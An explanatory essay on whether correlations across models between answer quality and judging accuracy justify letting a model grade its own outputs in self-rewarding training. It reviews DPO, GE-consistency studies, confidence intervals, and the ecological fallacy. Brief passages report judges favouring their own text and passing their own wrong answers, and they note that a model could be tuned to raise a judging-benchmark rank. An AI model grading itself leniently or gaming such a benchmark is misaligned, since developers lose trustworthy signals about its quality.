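# Can Cross-Model Correlations Justify Trusting a Model to Grade Its Own Outputs?

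## Self-grading in training and the argument from correlations across models

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, such as a question, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, draws one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of writing. Then they train it further by having its answers graded and updating its parameters (the numbers inside it that training adjusts) to make answers like the well-graded ones more probable. The grades can come from people, from a second model that imitates people's choices or, when the result can be checked, from software such as tests for code. The model can also grade its own answers, which is called self-grading. In self-rewarding training, those grades determine which of its answers the update reinforces.

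In studies that compare many models, the ones that write better answers are usually also better at assessing answers. This correlation is one argument for trusting a model that writes well to grade its own work. But it describes differences between models, so it doesn't show whether a single model can grade its own work reliably during training.

### Answers, judges and preference pairs

Because the model draws each word at random, the same prompt can give different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable next word, and at a higher one it picks less probable words more often. Training on grades needs this variety because a grader can only pick out a good answer if there is a worse one to compare it with.

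A judge is a language model that receives a prompt, an answer and scoring instructions, and outputs a score. It may also receive two answers and name the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the practice, found that most judges favour whichever answer comes first and that judges can prefer a long answer to a clearer short one. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) still lists bias among the known problems, along with judges sometimes inventing their own criteria. Researchers assess a judge by comparing its verdicts with an oracle, the standard a study treats as correct, which may be human labels, a checker or a stronger model. A model's evaluation ability is how often its verdicts agree with the oracle. Its generation ability is the average quality of its own answers over a set of prompts.

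Many training methods turn the grades into preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to train on such pairs directly, using a method usually called DPO. Each update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The update is larger for pairs that the model, measured against a frozen reference copy, still ranks in the wrong order.

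### One round of self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, combined these parts into a loop. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 worked examples of scoring that agreed with human rankings. After that, the model graded its own answers.

In an invented example of one round, the model samples four answers to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue". The same model then receives each answer with a guide that awards up to five points, and writes a short justification and a score. Scores vary between attempts, so the model scores each answer three times and the procedure averages the results.

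| Answer | Content | Model's average score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Correct, but leaves out why blue differs from red | 3.00 |
| B | Correct and simple: air scatters blue light more than red | 4.33 |
| C | Wrong: the sky reflects the sea | 2.00 |
| D | Correct, in words too hard for a child | 3.67 |

The procedure keeps B as the winner and C as the loser, and drops A and D. If the highest and lowest scores had been equal, it would have discarded the prompt. Yuan and colleagues collected 3,964 such pairs for their first DPO update and 6,942 for the second. After each update, the new model writes four answers to each new prompt and grades them. They hoped the model's judging would improve along with its writing, and it did over the few rounds they ran.

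The procedure only compares answers to the same prompt, so the scores in the table matter less than they seem to. Subtracting a point from each score would still leave B as the winner and C as the loser. The pairs would also stay the same if the model graded all answers about the sky harshly and all answers about cooking generously. Rafailov and colleagues show this in general. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then a second scoring function r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x), where f(x) depends only on the prompt, implies the same preferences and leads to the same optimal model.

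The same holds outside DPO. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training rule for a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The rule subtracts from each answer's score the mean score of all sampled answers to that prompt, which cancels any constant added to all the scores, although the size of the gaps between scores then matters as well as their order. Training therefore depends on how the judge ranks the model's own answers to the same prompt. A model could score all its answers a point too high and still train well. It could also train badly despite agreeing with human graders about most answers by most models, if it cannot rank four similar answers of its own.

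*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures a self-grading model by its "self-reward fidelity", defined as the expected value of 1 − |o(x, y) − r(x, y)|. Here o is the oracle's score and r is the model's own, both from 0 to 1, and the answers y come from the current model. If grades are pass or fail, this is the share of its own answers that the model grades as the oracle does. The measure rightly uses the answers the model is producing now, but on a graded scale it would fall if the model scored every answer too high by the same amount, even though that error has no effect on the training loop.

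### What a correlation across models says

A correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities move together across a set of data points. Pearson's coefficient, r, equals 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear trend. Spearman's coefficient applies the same calculation to ranks, so it equals 1 whenever both quantities put the data points in the same order. In a cross-model correlation, each data point is one model, with its generation ability on one axis and its evaluation ability on the other.

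Models can judge poorly even when their judging accuracy correlates perfectly with the quality of their answers. Suppose three models answer 40%, 60% and 80% of prompts well, and agree with the oracle on 51%, 52% and 53% of two-way comparisons. The correlation is exactly 1, but even the best judge is only slightly better than chance. The correlation measures how closely the two scores track each other across models. It doesn't measure how well any model judges or show why the scores are related.

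A correlation across models also leaves open whether the same relation holds within any one model. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) gives an example in which countries that drink more coffee per head produce more per hour worked, yet within a country the heavy coffee drinkers may be no more productive than anyone else, or even less productive. A model is like a country in this example, and its answers are like the inhabitants. Claims about self-grading need a within-model relation, measured across the answers, questions or training stages of a single model.

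### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the case for self-grading from cross-model evidence has four steps.

1. Across models, better generators are better judges.
2. This pattern reflects a link that operates inside each model.
3. So a capable model can judge its own answers.
4. So its grades can train it.

Few researchers argue all the way from correlations across models to self-grading in training. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found the cross-model pattern on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and code, and presented it as partial justification for relying on language models as evaluators. That claim is about judging in general, not training. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) found a strong correlation between models' ranks as generators and as judges. They suggest that if this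 consistency holds during training, a stronger model could better supervise its own training.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made a related argument earlier, in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They tested models of different sizes on 438 comparisons between a better and a worse response. Larger models chose correctly more often, and the trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would rival judges trained on human labels. They gave this as a reason to replace human labels for harmlessness with a model's verdicts. They too made their argument conditional on the supervisor's capability growing in proportion to that of the model it supervises, and on the supervisor staying aligned with its developers' goals. Their test used a fixed set of comparisons, so it did not show how well a model ranks responses it has just written.

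There is a decent case that answering and judging are linked within a model. Both use the same parameters, and knowing how air scatters light helps a model both write answer B and mark down answer C. Yuan and colleagues treat judging as another kind of instruction to follow, and suggest that this is why their model's judging improved in rounds that contained no new examples of judging. If this shared knowledge drives both abilities, it would produce both the cross-model pattern and sound self-grading. But the cross-model pattern would also appear if larger models with more training data were better at most things, regardless of how answering and judging relate across a single model's answers.

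A model that has absorbed the mistaken idea about the sea may write answer C and then give it full marks, because the same gap in knowledge causes both the answer and the grade. When a model grades another model's answers, it is less likely to share the mistakes in them.

### Three claims about a single model

"A link that operates inside each model" can mean at least three things, and a correlation across models measures none of them directly.

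Own-answer discrimination is the claim that when a model gives two answers to the same prompt and the oracle rates one higher, the model also scores that one higher more often than chance. The loop needs this because if the model's preferences were no better than chance, about half the pairs would be ranked wrongly and the update would not systematically favour good answers. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) states a closely related condition, that to improve itself reliably, a model should be better at telling good from bad among its earlier answers than at producing a good one directly. A judge can beat chance on average and still be biased. If it is right about 60% of pairs but consistently prefers the longer answer, it will train the model to write at length. The discrimination must also hold at every round, since each update changes both the judge and the answers it grades.

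Item-level coupling is the claim that a model judges well on the same questions that it answers well. The data points are now questions, so a coupled model might write and judge well on arithmetic and do both badly on chemistry. This would be evidence about how the two abilities relate, but the training loop doesn't depend on it, because each pair of answers comes from a single prompt. Strong coupling could even be a problem, because the model would judge best on questions where there is least to learn. Suppose answers are either right or wrong and the model gets a certain question right 95% of the time. Four samples will then include both a right and a wrong answer only about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴ − 0.05⁴), compared with 87.5% for a question it gets right half the time. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes choosing mathematics and logic problems of moderate difficulty for much the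 same reason, since very easy and very hard ones may carry little training signal.

The remaining claim, joint improvement, is that training which makes a model a better generator also makes it a better judge. A single round of training doesn't require this, nor does a loop that developers stop early, but a loop meant to keep improving does. As the answers get better, blunders like C become rare and the remaining differences become finer, until a judge that hasn't improved can no longer rank the answers. According to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, most self-rewarding methods try to improve the outputs but not the judge, which in effect relies on joint improvement happening by itself.

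A model that judges well may also fail to learn from its judgments. *S3Gym* (2026) studied models that play games, score their own moves and use the scores to select material for their own training. Accurate scoring in one stretch of play did not reliably lead to better results at the next test, and the two had a weak positive relation only in Minesweeper. Game-playing agents have to turn their scores into a strategy, which is more than a pairwise update requires, but the result shows that step 4 of the argument needs support beyond step 3.

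### Cheap grades and trained-in errors

Self-grading saves money because a model can grade thousands of answers without hired annotators. Its greater attraction is probably that it can be used on tasks with no answer key, such as writing a helpful explanation or a good short story. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), high-quality supervision also becomes harder to obtain as models scale.

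Developers of large models already use self-grading in training, though neither of the two described here relies on it alone. Kimi K2 ranks its own answers to open-ended tasks against written rubrics, and training keeps updating the judge on tasks with checkable results so that its standards stay tied to something external. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family from another Chinese developer, describes dropping the conventional reward model, a separate scorer that needs extensive human labelling. On tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained judges its own answers, and training uses a small set of human annotations to optimise judging and answering together.

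Such anchors are scarcest where self-grading would be most useful. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that every self-improvement loop amounts to a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment. They ranked formal verifiers as the strongest of these signals and a model's unaided assessment of itself as the weakest. They also found that self-training works where answers can be checked and degrades where they can't.

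A mistaken grade used in training can affect both the model's later answers and its later grades. If the model had scored C highest and B lowest, the update would have made the story about the sea more probable and changed the parameters used to judge the next round. Zhu and colleagues separated these two effects in an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on a safety task with GPT-5 as the oracle. They flipped some of the model's correct grades, so that at the start its grades matched the oracle's on 72.1% of its answers. They then compared two runs that shared the same first update. In one, the judge stayed frozen afterwards, and answer quality fell by a further 0.1 points by the third round. In the other, the judge kept changing with the model, and answer quality fell by a further 12.8 points. When the initial agreement was only 17%, the further falls were 6.0 and 48.8 points,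 respectively.

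## What studies across many models have measured

Liu and colleagues made the most direct test of the first premise, that better generators are better judges. They rank a set of models twice against the same oracle, first by the quality of the answers they write (R_g) and then by how well their verdicts on answers match the oracle's (R_e). Generation-evaluation consistency, or GE-consistency, is the correlation between the two rankings, written C(R_g, R_e). They use Spearman's coefficient for C. The value depends on which models, instructions and oracle the researchers choose.

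### Fifteen models and one oracle

The study covered 15 models: five versions of Llama, four of Qwen, three of Gemma, two of GPT, and Tulu 2. The oracle was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. To rank the models as generators, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each answer with an older model's, GPT-4's, answer to the same instruction. A model's score was the share of comparisons it won. To test the models as judges, they had each one pick the better answer in the same pairs and counted its verdict as right if it matched GPT-4o's.

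The judging score was Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. If p is the observed rate of agreement and e is the rate expected from guessing, kappa is (p − e)/(1 − e). If guessing would give 50% agreement, a judge that agrees with the oracle on 80% of pairs has a kappa of 0.6.

The two rankings had a correlation of 0.971 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 demanding, mostly technical requests. The correlation was about 0.94 on WildBench, which more evenly mixes creative writing, reasoning and requests for information, and 0.839 on AlpacaEval, whose 805 instructions are more open-ended. A correlation of 0.971 means the rankings are nearly the same. In the scores Liu and colleagues published for a reduced version of Arena-Hard, five of the 15 models have the same place in both rankings, eight differ by one place and two differ by two.

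Even so, some of these models were very poor judges. Llama 3 8B won 27% of its comparisons with GPT-4, but its kappa as a judge was 0.06, barely better than guessing. This low score hardly weakens the correlation, because the model also ranked near the bottom as a generator.

### The filter and the margin of error

GPT-4o compared every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and often preferred a different answer the second time. Liu and colleagues excluded those pairs from the judging test, which removed 58.3% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval and 50.7% on Arena-Hard. With all pairs included, the correlations fall to 0.743 and 0.793.

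The filter is justified because an oracle's verdict that depends on which answer comes first can't serve as the correct verdict, and marking judges against it adds noise that hides whatever relation exists. But as Liu and colleagues point out, the filter probably also removes pairs in which the two answers are too similar for an objective preference. A model that grades its own samples will often have to judge such pairs, although taking the best and worst of four samples widens the gap a little. The high correlations were therefore measured on the easier half of the comparisons.

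Fifteen data points also leave a wide margin of error. The usual estimate transforms the correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), or 0.29 for 15 models. A correlation of 0.839 gives a z of 1.22, with a 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) from 0.65 to 1.78. Converted back to correlations, that is 0.57 to 0.95. The method is only approximate for rank correlations, and the true intervals are probably somewhat wider.

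| Instructions | Pairs used for judging | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Filtered | 0.839 | 0.57 to 0.95 |
| AlpacaEval | All | 0.743 | 0.37 to 0.91 |
| Arena-Hard | Filtered | 0.971 | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard | All | 0.793 | 0.47 to 0.93 |
| WildBench | Filtered | 0.939 | 0.82 to 0.98 |

These intervals treat the 15 models as independent, which they aren't. Three of them are successive 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, and models from one family share much of their training data and methods. If the 15 carried only as much information as eight independent models, the interval for the correlation of 0.839 would run from 0.33 to 0.97. Liu and colleagues checked that their result stays stable when they remove any one model, but removing one of these Llama models leaves the other two in.

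The intervals for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard overlap, so the difference between them may be partly due to chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions, since technical requests are easier to judge objectively. The two tests also used different versions of GPT-4 as the baseline. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) shows, with 22 newer models, that the choice of baseline affects how well a judge's ranking of models matches the human ranking, and that middling baselines work best. This is probably because a very strong or very weak baseline beats or loses to nearly every other model, so the results reveal little about how those models compare with each other.

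### Does the shared oracle create the correlation?

Both rankings used GPT-4o's judgments as the standard. If GPT-4o favors long, heavily formatted answers, a model with the same bias would tend to write answers that GPT-4o rates highly and to agree with GPT-4o as a judge. The two rankings would then correlate even if neither depended much on quality.

The published scores allow a check on this. Liu and colleagues later added eight models and had a second oracle, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, label the Arena-Hard pairs. With GPT-4o still scoring the models' answers but Claude's labels used to measure how well they judge, the correlation is 0.97 for the original 15 models, the same as before. For all 23 it is 0.92, compared with 0.89 when GPT-4o does both. GPT-4o had still filtered the pairs, so the two oracles aren't fully independent.

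Liu and colleagues also made a comparison based on human judgments for both rankings. They tested the 23 models as judges on HelpSteer3, a collection of human verdicts on pairs of answers, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models. The correlation was 0.81, so the general pattern is not just a result of using GPT-4o's judgments.

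The choice of oracle affects the order of the best models much more. When Claude's labels replace GPT-4o's, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises from tenth to first among the 23 judges, and an earlier version of GPT-4o falls from second to a tie for seventh. Liu and colleagues call this self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text.

They also used each of the 15 models in turn as the oracle, excluding it from the ranking. The correlations were mostly well below those with GPT-4o. With Llama 3 70B as the oracle, the correlation on Arena-Hard was still about 0.9, but it was much lower with small models such as Llama 3 8B. These low correlations are only weak evidence against a link between writing and judging, because an oracle that answered at random would give a correlation of zero whatever the models' abilities. They do matter for self-grading, where the model in training serves as the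 oracle and may be no stronger than the models that did badly here.

### What the judges compared

Each pair in the judging test consisted of an answer from one of the 15 models and an answer from GPT-4. As a result, only about one pair in fifteen included a judge's own writing, and no pair included two answers from the same judge. The eight models added later judged none of their own answers.

As a result, GE-consistency barely depends on how well models grade themselves. If all 15 models judged other models' answers as they did in the study but could only guess when one of the answers was their own, each kappa would drop by about a fifteenth, from 0.75 to 0.70 for instance. The order of the judges and the correlation would hardly change.

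Ranking models is also easier for a judge than grading single answers. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested 13 judges on nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Mistral 7B, a small model, agreed only moderately with human markers on individual answers, scoring 66 out of 100 on a chance-corrected measure on which people scored 96. Yet its ranking of the nine models correlated with the human ranking at 0.98. A program that only checked whether the reference answer appeared in the text matched that correlation. Averaging over hundreds of answers largely cancels the errors on single ones, and a judge that is too strict with every model still gets the order right. In a training update, each pair of answers rests on only a few scores, so errors within the pair don't average out in this way.

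### What the authors claim

Liu and colleagues distinguish GE-consistency from generator-validator consistency, which is whether a single model endorses as a judge what it wrote as a generator. They cite earlier work in which models often failed to do this, for instance by rejecting their own answer to a mathematics problem. They also say that GE-consistency can be high even if every model is inconsistent in this way, because it only requires models that judge better than others to generate better too.

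Their remark about self-improvement depends on the consistency holding during training, which they did not test. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that self-improvement requires a model to assess its own outputs accurately, and they call for further research. They do not present the 0.971 as evidence that self-grading works.

The paper does propose one use, a benchmark called AlignEval that ranks models only by how well they judge. It contains 2,671 pairs with fixed labels, so testing a new model requires no outside judge. Across the 23 models, its ranking has a correlation of 0.86 with Chatbot Arena's when the labels come from GPT-4o and 0.89 when they come from Claude. IFEval, which uses software to check whether answers follow precise instructions and involves no judging, reaches 0.92. Averaging the AlignEval and IFEval ranks gives 0.95.

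A test that involves no judging predicts human votes at least as well as a judging test does, which is consistent with the view that stronger models are simply better at most things.

Liu and colleagues also warn that a developer could raise a model's AlignEval rank by fine-tuning it to be a good judge, without making its answers much better. If so, a correlation between judging and answering ability among ordinarily trained models may not hold for models trained to improve only one of the two.

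### Models of similar strength

The correlation over all 23 models depends heavily on the gap between strong and weak models. Among the 12 best writers, the correlation between published writing and judging scores is only 0.36 when GPT-4o's labels are used. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks second as a writer and tenth as a judge, while Llama 3.3 70B ranks twelfth as a writer and fifth as a judge. With only 12 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.77, so writing and judging could be fairly well correlated among strong models or not correlated at all.

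Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, found the same weakening with a different measure. A model's Elo score summarises how often it wins in Chatbot Arena. They wanted to predict this score from the model's behaviour as a judge, without using any correct answers. They gave 24 judges 2,800 questions, each with answers from two models, grouped into 140 match-ups of 20 questions. If a judge prefers one model's answer on a share p of the questions in a match-up, the variance of its choices is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. The judge's consistency score is 1 minus four times its average variance across match-ups. A judge that picked the same model on 18 of the 20 questions in every match-up would score 0.64, and one that split every match-up evenly would score 0.

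The 24 judges scored between 0.09 and 0.26, roughly what a judge would get by choosing the same winner 65% to 75% of the time. These scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the judges' own Elo scores. When Ramaswamy and colleagues plotted the results, the judges fell into three clusters. The correlation was 0.74 within the weakest cluster, 0.76 within the middle one and 0.12 within the strongest.

The correlation of 0.12 comes from ten models, and its confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.70. The clusters were also drawn after the plot had been seen, and the paper notes that Elo scores are noisy. A narrower range of ability usually shrinks a correlation even if the underlying relation is the same. Still, the paper itself states that the measure can't tell the best models apart. A model partway through self-rewarding training differs much less from its previous version than GPT-4o does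 from Mistral 7B.

Consistency is also a doubtful measure of evaluation ability. A judge that always preferred one model's style would score high on consistency whether or not that model's answers were better. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) examines a different kind of consistency, whether a judge repeats its own scores, and finds in two small models that this is clearly distinct from agreement with human ratings.

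### When one answer is right and the other wrong

Preferences can depend on taste, but Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, used questions with checkable answers in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o, kept the questions it got right in some samples and wrong in others, and formed 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Judging these pairs is much closer to self-grading than judging the pairs in AlignEval, because one model wrote both answers.

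Each judge saw a pair of answers in both orders and had to pick the right one each time. Contradictory verdicts counted as wrong. A judge that guessed at random each time would therefore score about 25%, and one that picked an answer at random but kept the same choice in both orders would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with the better of two prompts. Claude 3 Haiku scored 33%, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 81% at its highest setting.

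Tan and colleagues then had four models solve the same problems and reported that judging accuracy was "highly correlated" with solving accuracy.

| Model | Solves the problem | Picks the right answer | Solves, coding only | Picks, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
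| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

The models' overall scores for solving problems and for recognising correct solutions correlate at 0.99, but with only four models, the confidence interval extends down to about 0.47. Similar overall scores can also hide large gaps between the two skills, in opposite directions in different subjects. All four models solved coding problems more often than they recognised a correct solution, and in mathematics they did the reverse. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64% of the coding problems but picked the right solution for only 26%.

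Tan and colleagues repeated the procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the writer to test whether the pairs were unusually hard for the model that wrote them. On GPT-4o's pairs, Claude had scored 64.3% and GPT-4o 56.6%. On Claude's pairs, Claude scored 44.8% and GPT-4o 53.9%. Claude's pairs were somewhat harder for other judges as well, but Claude's score fell by 19.5 percentage points and GPT-4o's by only 2.7. Part of the reason may be that each set contains only problems on which its writer is unreliable. Self-rewarding training has the same difficulty because it also needs answers that vary in quality.

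In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied what a judge needs to be accurate. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, each taking about an hour to create and check. Six models answered these questions and 40 others on mathematics and reasoning, and human annotators marked the 1,200 answers. Five of the models also acted as judges, picking the correct answer from pairs with one right answer and one wrong one. The table gives each judge's kappa with the human verdicts, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

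| Judge | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it got wrong | Questions it got wrong, with a human-written answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Agreement on the questions in the middle column recovers when the judge is given a correct answer, so it was low mainly because the judge lacked the answer, not just because the questions were harder to judge. When GPT-4o used its own wrong answer as the reference, its kappa fell further, to 0.16. Krumdick and colleagues also found that models passed their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers.

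These results are the best support so far for the second premise, because they suggest that shared knowledge links the two abilities within each model. But they also mean the grades are least reliable where the model most needs correction through training.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the GE-consistency experiment with the models of 2026, but researchers have recently tested how stable judge rankings are. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks, including JudgeBench. The judges came from nine providers and included leading models from April 2026. A judge's rank shifted by up to 14 positions between benchmarks. If judging skill depends that much on the test, its correlation with writing skill must too, so a high correlation on Arena-Hard can't be assumed to hold for judging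 in general.

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) planted errors of different types in correct answers and asked seven judges to choose between the correct and flawed versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge in general ability, was the worst at noticing omissions, while GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, tied for first. The rank correlation between general ability and noticing omissions was −0.27 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the flawed answers, and it was also negative in the original set. Seven judges are too few to establish a negative relation, and their scores on omissions in the Claude-written set were within ten points of each other, about the margin of error for a single judge.

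## Why a correlation across groups can fail inside each group

Even if models that write better also judged better on every test, the pattern would describe only differences between models. Sociologists faced the same difficulty because they wanted to know how people behaved but often had figures only for the areas where those people lived.

### Race, birthplace and illiteracy in the 1930 census

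Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, showed that correlations across areas can be misleading about individuals. For each of the nine census divisions of the United States, he took the percentage of residents aged ten or over who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate. The correlation between these percentages was 0.946. He then classified each of the 97 million individuals as Black or white and as literate or illiterate, and found a correlation of 0.203. He also compared area and individual correlations between being born abroad and being illiterate.

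| Relation with illiteracy | Across 9 divisions | Across 48 states | Across individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being born abroad | −0.619 | −0.526 | 0.118 |

For the foreign-born, the correlation across areas even has the opposite sign from the correlation across individuals. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the United States. Yet areas with more immigrants tended to have higher literacy, because immigrants had mostly settled in regions where the native-born were more literate.

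Geography also accounts for much of the individual correlation of 0.203. Robinson printed full counts for four divisions, all outside the South, and those counts give a correlation between race and illiteracy of less than 0.04 within each division. About 4% of Black residents in those four divisions were illiterate, compared with 19% in the other five, which include the whole South. The white rate was just under 3% in both sets of divisions.

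The result also depends on how the areas are drawn, as the difference between states and divisions shows. In a simulation in *A Unified Theory of Scale* (Huang, 2026), two variables had a correlation of 0.35 across 400 small units. Grouping those units into 20 connected areas in different ways gave correlations from −0.95 to 1.00. Answers are already grouped by the model that produced them, but researchers do choose which models to include.

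### Splitting the covariance

A short derivation explains how the levels can disagree. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation. Let x be the quality of an answer according to the oracle and y the score that the model gives its own answer. Write x̄ for the mean quality of all answers by all models, and x̄ₘ for the mean quality of one model's answers. Each answer's deviation then has two parts:

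x − x̄ = (x − x̄ₘ) + (x̄ₘ − x̄)

The scores y split in the same way. Multiplying the two expressions gives four products, which we average over all answers. Two of them pair a deviation inside a model with a deviation between models. These average to zero, because the between-model factor is the same for all of a model's answers and the deviations inside the model cancel out. That leaves:

total covariance = average of (x̄ₘ − x̄)(ȳₘ − ȳ) + average of (x − x̄ₘ)(y − ȳₘ)

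The first term, the between-model part, depends only on the models' means. The second, the within-model part, depends only on how each model's answers and scores vary around those means. Neither part determines the other. For example, adding two points to every score one model gives changes its mean but not its deviations, and shuffling its scores among its answers can change the within-model part without changing its mean.

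Huang gives the same split for correlations, in a form equivalent to Robinson's:

r = √(b₁b₂) × r(between) + √((1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)) × r(within)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the shares of the variance in quality and in scores that lie between groups. Suppose both shares are 10%, the correlation between groups is 0.9 and the correlation within them is 0.1. The overall correlation is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, similar to Robinson's result for race.

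### Three models that can't rank their own answers

Suppose three models each write four answers to a prompt and score them, and an oracle rates the quality of every answer.

| Model | Quality of its four answers | Its own scores for them | Mean quality | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Middle | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 4, 6, 4, 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Strong | 6, 6, 8, 8 | 6, 8, 6, 8 | 7 | 7 |

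The correlation between mean quality and mean score across the three models is 1. Inside each model it is 0, because good and bad answers get the same mixture of high and low scores. When all twelve answers are pooled, the between-model covariance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67 and the within-model covariance is 0. Quality and score each have a total variance of 2.67 + 1 = 3.67, so the pooled correlation is 2.67/3.67 = 0.73.

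Scores like these could arise if each model had learned how good its answers usually are, but not which ones are better. They would be useless for self-rewarding training. If the procedure picked a strong-model answer with a score of 8 as the winner and one with a score of 6 as the loser, the winner would be better a quarter of the time, worse a quarter of the time and equally good half the time.

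Each model can even give its worse answers higher scores without changing the correlation across models. If the strong model scored its answers 8, 8, 6, 6 and the other two followed the same pattern, each model's mean would stay the same, so the cross-model correlation would still be 1. Within each model the correlation would be −1, so training would reinforce the worse answers. The pooled correlation would still be positive, at 0.45, because the differences between models outweigh those within them.

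This last pattern is Simpson's paradox, in which an association across a whole population reverses within its subgroups. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) argues that the paradox is most likely when researchers draw conclusions about one level from data on another. Robinson's case is slightly different because he compared group averages with individuals, whereas Simpson's paradox involves pooled individuals and the subgroups they belong to.

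### Other models' answers and a model's own

The table above uses mean self-scores, which the studies across many models did not measure. They compared how well models write with how accurately they judge answers that mostly came from other models. An example closer to those measurements looks like this:

| Model | Win rate as a writer | Accuracy on others' answers | Accuracy on pairs of its own answers |
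|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| Middle | 45% | 70% | 51% |
| Strong | 70% | 80% | 50% |

Win rate and accuracy on others' answers have a correlation of exactly 1, yet every model's accuracy on its own answers is close to chance. The last column doesn't affect the correlation, so it could contain any numbers.

The term "ecological fallacy" only partly fits this problem. *Geography, inequities, and the social determinants of health in transplantation* dates the term to 1958, and Robinson's paper doesn't use it. *What can ecological studies tell us about death?* quotes a definition from Gail and Benichou, in which the fallacy is to assume that an association between two group-level variables equals "the association between the corresponding variables at the individual level". The definition therefore requires each group-level variable to have a corresponding individual-level one.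 Robinson's variables meet this requirement, because a division's illiteracy rate is the average of its residents' illiteracy, counted as 0 or 1.

A model's evaluation ability is also an average, and its individual-level counterpart is whether the model judged a given comparison correctly. Someone who infers from the cross-model correlation that a model judges best on the questions it answers best (item-level coupling) commits the ecological fallacy in the strict sense, because the variables are the same but the data points change from models to questions.

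The conclusion "this model ranks its own answers correctly 80% of the time" is on the same level as the published measure, since both are accuracy rates for a single model. But the published measure covers other models' answers, and the conclusion is about the model's own. This is like inferring that a teacher who marks other people's essays well can also mark their own. More data on other models' answers wouldn't settle the question, and neither would breaking the existing data down by question.

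Joint improvement is the claim that training which improves a model's writing also improves its judging. Inferring this from a correlation across models again shifts the level, from different models to successive stages of one model's training. The label fits more loosely here because a model's published scores usually describe its final version, not an average over its training.

### Close answers

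Changing which answers a model grades can lower its accuracy even if it has no special difficulty with its own writing. Suppose an unbiased judge gives each answer a score equal to its true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two scores then has noise with a standard deviation of √2. If the true qualities differ by d, the judge ranks the pair correctly with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

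The judge picks the better answer 92% of the time when two answers differ by 2 points, but only 64% of the time when they differ by 0.5, even though it is equally precise in both cases.

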